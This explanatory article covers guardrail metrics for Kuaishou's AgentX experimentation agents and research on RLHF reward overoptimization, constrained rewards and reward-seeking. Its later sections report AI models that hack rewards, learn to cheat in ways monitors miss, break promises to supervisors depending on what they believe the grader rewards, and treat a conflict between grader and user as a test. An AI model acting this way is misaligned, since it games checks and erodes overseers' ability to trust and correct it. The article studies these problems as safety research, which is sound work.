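At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, AI agents now run much of the A/B testing process. *AgentX* (2026), a technical report by the team that built the system, describes agents that propose changes to the recommendation algorithm, write the code, run the tests and recommend which changes to keep. People review the ideas and the launches.

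In three weeks, three AgentX workers (parallel copies of the system) produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 reached an A/B test and 10 qualified for a full launch. The eight successful changes to the main feed raised the time users spent in the app by a cumulative 0.561%. If that total is the sum of separate test results, it is probably somewhat too high, because picking the winners of many tests favours changes whose measured gains were partly luck.

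The agents rely on running many experiments. Each worker ran about 12 at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer, but only 2.7% of its ideas reached launch, compared with 5.1% of an engineer's. Testing more changes means more can pass by luck. At the usual 5% significance level, 100 changes with no effect would produce two or three apparent improvements. Guardrails therefore matter more for these agents than for a team that tries a few well-chosen ideas.

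Kuaishou sets guardrail metrics separately for each business area, such as live streaming, e-commerce or advertising. It checks each experiment mainly against the guardrails for its own area, plus a small set of stability metrics that apply everywhere. The system combines several business objectives into a lifetime-value score, so a fall in one metric does not automatically stop a change. Severe deterioration still blocks the change, while moderate deterioration sends it to human reviewers, who can approve it if the gain is large enough. Some metrics are only monitored.

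The team argues that strict guardrails reject too many good changes, as happens when a change must pass many separate tests. A single combined score avoids most of those rejections. Spotify uses larger tests instead, but these would take a lot of resources in a system meant to run dozens at once.

The drawback is that a limit becomes a trade-off again. Suppose the score gives watch time a weight of 0.7 and user retention a weight of 0.3. A change that raises watch time by 1% and lowers retention by 2% scores 0.7 − 0.6, or +0.1, and passes unless Kuaishou counts a 2% loss of retention as severe. The protection depends on the weights and the threshold for a severe loss, and the description of the guardrails includes neither. Like the price Amazon put on an unsubscribe, the weights are estimates of long-term value, and an error in them affects every experiment that uses the score.

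Separate guardrails for each area can also miss harm that a change in one area causes in another. A change to the main feed could hurt e-commerce in a way that the shared stability metrics don't cover. Airbnb's escalation rule was meant to bring this kind of harm to the affected team. Human review takes time, and AgentX went from 15 concurrent experiments to 60 during the three weeks, so borderline cases could increase faster than the number of people available to review them.

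In one experiment in *AgentX*, the system responded to small warning signs. The agents tried promoting videos that people later shared, saved or replayed. User watch time rose by only 0.021%, which was not statistically reliable, while active devices fell by 0.023% and several measures of variety declined. The agents suspected that the change was also promoting clickbait, so they redesigned it to count these signals only above a quality threshold and to adjust their weight to how active each user was. In the new test, user watch time rose by 0.071% and the team described the user-experience guardrails as stable. However, *AgentX* gives no new figures for active devices or variety, so readers can't check whether those measures recovered.

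AgentX also records why each experiment failed, including whether a guardrail got worse, and the agents consult these records before proposing new ideas. If promoting certain videos to infrequent users once hurt retention, the system treats similar proposals as risky. This should prevent repeated harm, but it also means the guardrails influence which ideas the agents propose. Over many rounds, the agents may start to favour changes that do well on the measured guardrails, including some that cause harm nobody measures. The three-week trial provides no evidence on whether this happens.

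The system also has some freedom in how it judges its own work, which is a risk. The evaluation agent chooses a statistical method based on the available data, and it can shorten or shift the analysis period when data are missing. Each choice may be sensible, but this flexibility creates more ways to find a favourable result. AgentX records the method and period with every verdict, so a reviewer can at least check them.

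In a separate process for developing recommendation models, the agents must also predict how a change will work, and the system checks the training logs for signs that it worked that way. One new component slightly improved a model's accuracy, but the system did not count the gain because the logs showed the component had been almost inactive throughout training. After a one-line fix, the component worked as predicted and the improvement was about seven times as large. A guardrail metric would not have caught the problem, because no other metric had got worse.

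The results do not show how many A/B tests the guardrails stopped. Of the 268 ideas rejected before reaching users, only about three (1.2%) were in a category that combined guardrail risk with weak hypotheses and a high chance of no effect. Nearly two-thirds were rejected because another experiment was already using the same setting. Of the 100 ideas that reached users, about 90 did not qualify for launch, and the team does not separate those that harmed a guardrail metric from those that didn't help. Its claim that the design catches harmful changes without suppressing good ones is therefore untested. Kuaishou could test it by applying strict limits to the same 100 experiments, then retesting with more users the changes on which the strict limits and the current rule disagree.

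## Guardrails inside the reward: theory and experiments on training language models

An A/B test chooses among a few versions of a product that somebody has already built. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts a model towards whatever scores well, thousands of times over. For a chatbot, the score often comes from a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements which answers people prefer. Developers show people pairs of answers and fit a score R for each answer so that

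P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(R₂ − R₁))

If the first answer leads by one point, people should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, 88% of the time. Training then adjusts the chatbot to raise R. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The reward model is a proxy for what people want, so Goodhart's law applies to it. Overoptimization means training against a proxy reward past the point where the true goal starts to decline. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Instead of paying people to judge every answer, they used a large "gold" reward model to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then trained a chatbot against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger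 reward models and more data reduced the problem.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, trace much of this over-optimization to answers unlike any the reward model learned from. They sorted a chatbot's answers by whether the reward model's training data supported every word choice. The reward model agreed with the gold model about which of two answers was better 75.9% of the time for supported answers, but only 58.1% of the time for unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%. Unsupported answers also became more common as training went on.

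Product teams rarely meet this problem in such a severe form, because people design the variants and few would propose a bizarre one. The Bing bug raised revenue by accident, whereas training searches for whatever raises the reward, including errors of that kind. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words. If a reward model overrates only some of them, training can still move towards those.

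### Correcting the reward model as training goes on

One remedy is to keep updating the proxy, much as Bing revised its OEC every year. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, the current chatbot answered 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the answers. A new proxy with 70 million parameters learned from the labels, and a chatbot with 410 million parameters then trained on the proxy for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions eight times with different random seeds.

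They used KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same answers, to measure how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200 nats (the unit of KL divergence). By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance if each round restarted from the original chatbot. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, and most methods gained little after the third round.

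Continuing from the latest chatbot instead of starting again worked badly. When those runs overoptimized early, later rounds did not repair them, and the average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Some overoptimization remained in every version. The models were tiny and the judge was simulated, so the effect sizes may not carry over to commercial chatbots. Still, the experiment shows that switching to a better proxy can fail to undo what a chatbot has already learned from a worse one.

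### A weighted sum or a limit

A developer can also add a guardrail, for example a second reward model that scores safety. Call the target score r₁ and the guardrail score r₂. One design adds them with a fixed weight w, as Amazon's e-mail formula did with unsubscribes:

maximize r₁ + w × r₂

The other design sets a minimum level m for the guardrail:

maximize r₁, subject to r₂ ≥ m

Here is an invented choice among three ways a model could behave:

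| Option | Target | Guardrail | Sum with a weight of 2 | Meets a limit of −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| B | 14 | −1 | 12 | Yes |
| C | 30 | −8 | 14 | No |

With a weight of 2, C wins because its large gain outweighs its large harm. With a limit of −2, C is excluded and B wins. B also wins with a weight between about 2.3 and 4, and A wins with a higher weight. The two designs can therefore give the same result, but to set the weight, a developer has to know roughly how much the model could gain on the target by doing harm, which is hard to know before training. A limit doesn't require that estimate, as with unsubscribes.

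Training needs a single score to raise, so algorithms turn the limit back into a weight. This weight, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ, rises while the model breaks the limit and falls, though never below zero, while the model keeps within it:

score = r₁ + λ × (r₂ − m)

new λ = max(0, λ + step × (m − r₂))

With a step size of 0.1, λ starts at 0. C wins at first and breaks the limit by 6, so λ rises by 0.6 a round until it reaches 2.4, where B overtakes C. B is inside the limit by 1, so λ falls by 0.1 a round until it reaches 2.2, where C wins again and λ rises to 2.8. From then on, the cycle is six rounds of B and one of C. The average guardrail score over the cycle is (6 × −1 − 8) ÷ 7 = −2, which is exactly the limit.

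The algorithm therefore meets the limit on average while choosing the harmful option one time in seven. A chatbot can do the same by behaving like B in most conversations and like C in a few. A limit on the average permits this mixture, so developers who care about the worst conversations need a limit on those.

### Harm that neither score covers

A further option, D, scores 20 on the target and 0 on the guardrail, but does great harm that nobody measures. With a weight of 2 it beats C by 20 to 14, and with a limit of −2 it beats B by 20 to 14. A stricter guardrail increases D's lead from 6 points to 9 with a weight of 3, and to 10 with a limit of 0. Even a chatbot that can mix its behaviour to meet the limit of −2 on average would choose D three-quarters of the time and C the rest.

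Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general result about such omissions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but the proxy reward covers only some of them. Improving any attribute uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. A system that keeps optimizing the proxy pushes the omitted attributes down to their lowest levels, because anything spent on them could raise the proxy instead. The paper also gives the conditions under which total value to people becomes arbitrarily low.

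The length of a chatbot's answer is a simple example of a limited resource. If the reward covers helpfulness and politeness but not warnings about risk, each warning takes up words that could have earned reward, so training tends to remove it. A guardrail for warnings would fix that case, but anything else the reward omits would remain unprotected, and the theorem applies even if only one attribute is omitted.

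The theorem's conclusion depends on its assumptions. An omitted attribute may not fall if it takes no resources to maintain, and it may even rise if it improves along with the target. The theorem also assumes that optimization continues indefinitely, whereas real training stops. As remedies, the paper proposes letting the reward refer to the full state of the world, so that a system can leave unmentioned attributes as they were, and letting people revise the proxy as they see the results.

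### Caps, limits and worst cases

Ted Moskovitz and colleagues proposed limiting the target itself in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023). Their chatbot trained on several reward models at once. For each, they looked for the point beyond which a higher score no longer improved a separate evaluation, then used Lagrange multipliers to hold the score near that point. They found that these points shift when the reward models are correlated, so a developer can't safely find each one separately. In the four-option example, D would still win if the target score were capped at 15, but its lead over B under the limit would fall from 6 points to 1.

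Finding the cap requires an evaluation that tracks the true goal better than the reward models do. Dai and colleagues also object that caps hold the chatbot near its starting point even where the reward model is still reliable. Their method assigns the lowest possible value to word choices that the reward model's training data does not support, and doesn't change the values of supported ones. It outperformed the methods they compared it with in simulated tests, but it can't correct errors the reward model makes on answers similar to its training data.

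In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) tested the minimum-level design on about 74,000 training comparisons that people had labelled separately for safety and helpfulness. They made safety the target and helpfulness the guardrail, the reverse of the usual arrangement. To meet the guardrail, the trained model had to close 70% of the gap between the starting helpfulness score and the best one available. Training reduced the shortfall from 0.2394 to 0.0006, and on about 7,000 test comparisons it was zero. The safety score improved from −1.90 to −1.60.

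Fitted reward models produced these scores, and no person judged the result. The experiment shows that the algorithm can meet a limit on a learned score, but not that the answers were helpful enough. The model also only had to choose between two existing answers to each prompt, so it lacked the freedom to search that causes overoptimization. Latham and Moharrami state that their guarantee covers the average over prompts, not each answer.

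A stricter variant in their theory, which resembles a non-inferiority test, raises the limit by an estimate of the largest likely error in the guardrail's reward model. If the estimated helpfulness passes the raised limit, the true helpfulness passes the original one with high probability. The error bound assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer, so it offers no protection when those features omit something important.

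All of these methods trust the proxy to some degree. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the true reward has a known correlation r with the proxy on the behaviour of a reference model, such as the chatbot before training. Many possible true rewards fit that description. Their algorithm trains the model to do as well as possible under the worst of them:

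maximize over models (minimum over rewards that fit (expected reward))

They show that the true reward must then improve on the reference model by at least

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

Here g is the gain on the proxy, both gains are in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the new model's behaviour departs from the reference model's. Suppose r is 0.6 and g is 1. If χ² is 1.25, the true reward improves by at least 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.2. If χ² is 5, the bound is 0.6 − 0.8 × 2, or −1.0, so the true reward could fall seriously despite the same proxy gain.

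This offers some protection against option D even if nobody has named the harm in advance, because D departs so far from known behaviour. One of the five test environments, a pandemic simulation, has a proxy that counts infections, the level of restrictions and how smoothly they change, but omits political cost, which the true reward weights as heavily as infections. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulations. Their method had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of these correlations.

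On the true rewards, however, the method was only competitive with the earlier ones. Its clearest advantage was in the worst-case score, which is what it trains on. The developer also has to choose r without seeing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case score. The guarantee does not apply if the new model does things that the reference model never did, and these may include the most harmful options a capable model finds.

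### When the guardrail becomes a target

The main objection to putting a guardrail in the reward is that training optimizes the guardrail too, so a model may learn to satisfy it without becoming any safer. The same objection applied to OpenAI's sycophancy score. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with monitors that look for cheating during training. Penalizing the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect, so a monitor that works early in training may miss cheating later.

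Their alternative uses the monitor without penalizing the model. It confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. This prevented cheating, including some that the monitors could not detect, while the model still learned the task. The experiments used small models and simple monitors.

A harmful trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* demonstrates this with the Price equation, which biologists use to predict how selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form:

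change in average trait = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

Suppose 20% of a chatbot's answers are flattering and earn an average reward of 0.7, while the rest earn 0.5. If each round of training scales the share of each kind of answer in proportion to its average reward, the flattering share rises to 26% after one round and 57% after five. The result is the same whether the reward model responds to flattery itself or to something that tends to come with it. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) left a trait out of the reward entirely. The trait rose when it was positively correlated with the rewarded quality and fell when the correlation was negative.

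Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework, trait selection decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several training pipelines. For guardrails, this suggests measuring which traits correlate with a high guardrail score before adding that score to the reward. If concealing harm raises the score as reliably as avoiding it, training will favour both.

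Trying to work out what the grader rewards is one trait that could earn a model reward almost everywhere. The grader is whatever scores the model. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and a well-meaning one act alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

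To separate them, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. Both then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor not to use a certain tool. The difference between the copies is the grader gap:

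grader gap = rate of broken promises when the grader rewards completion − rate when it rewards honesty

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time in one condition and 24% in the other, a gap of 16 points. For a late version the rates were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. On questions of coding style, late versions also sided with the grader more than early ones did, while their preferences between other authorities changed much less.

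The 9% result depended on what the model had learned about the grader. The model kept its promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, but the same model broke it nearly every time when it had learned the opposite. A developer who saw only the 9% would not know this and could conclude that an honesty guardrail had worked.

It is unclear how general this result is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against assuming that such training automatically produces reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* suggests one reason models might differ. In its mathematical toy model, more varied training tasks make reward-seeking more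 likely, because a habit rewarded on every task outcompetes habits that are each rewarded on only one. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference between o3 and Olmo.

### Measures kept out of training

The usual reply to the objection is to keep some measures out of the reward and use them only to check the finished model. In the overoptimization experiments, the proxy score rose throughout, and researchers could see the damage only because the chatbot had never trained on the gold score. With the GPT-4o update, by contrast, OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to test it.

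A held-out measure must be kept out of the reward, and its errors must be independent of the reward model's. If it was trained on the same comparisons as the reward model, it may overrate the same strange answers. Ensembles, which score each answer with several reward models, can have a similar problem. Dai and colleagues point out that all the models can be wrong in the same direction on unfamiliar answers.

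Developers also use held-out measures to choose which model to release, which is a weak form of optimization. Suppose the true quality of candidate models has a standard deviation of 1, and the held-out measure has random errors of the same size. If a developer tests two models and picks the higher scorer, its score will overstate its quality by 0.4 on average. With 20 models, the average overstatement is 1.3. Selection still helps, because the winner's true quality is also 1.3 above average, but half of the apparent gain is error.

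Using a measure to choose among 20 models exploits it far less than training on it for thousands of steps. The exploitation grows if a team adjusts the training after each failed check and tries again, because the team then keeps whatever passes. Fresh test cases help with errors specific to particular questions, but not if the measure always misses the same kind of harm.

Reward-seeking models pose a further difficulty because they may recognize a held-out test and guess what it rewards. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test, and submitted the code that the user would prefer. To avoid this problem, they changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt. They also checked the method on models already known to favor the grader or the user. On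 one coding habit, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original model and 86 for a version trained to cheat.
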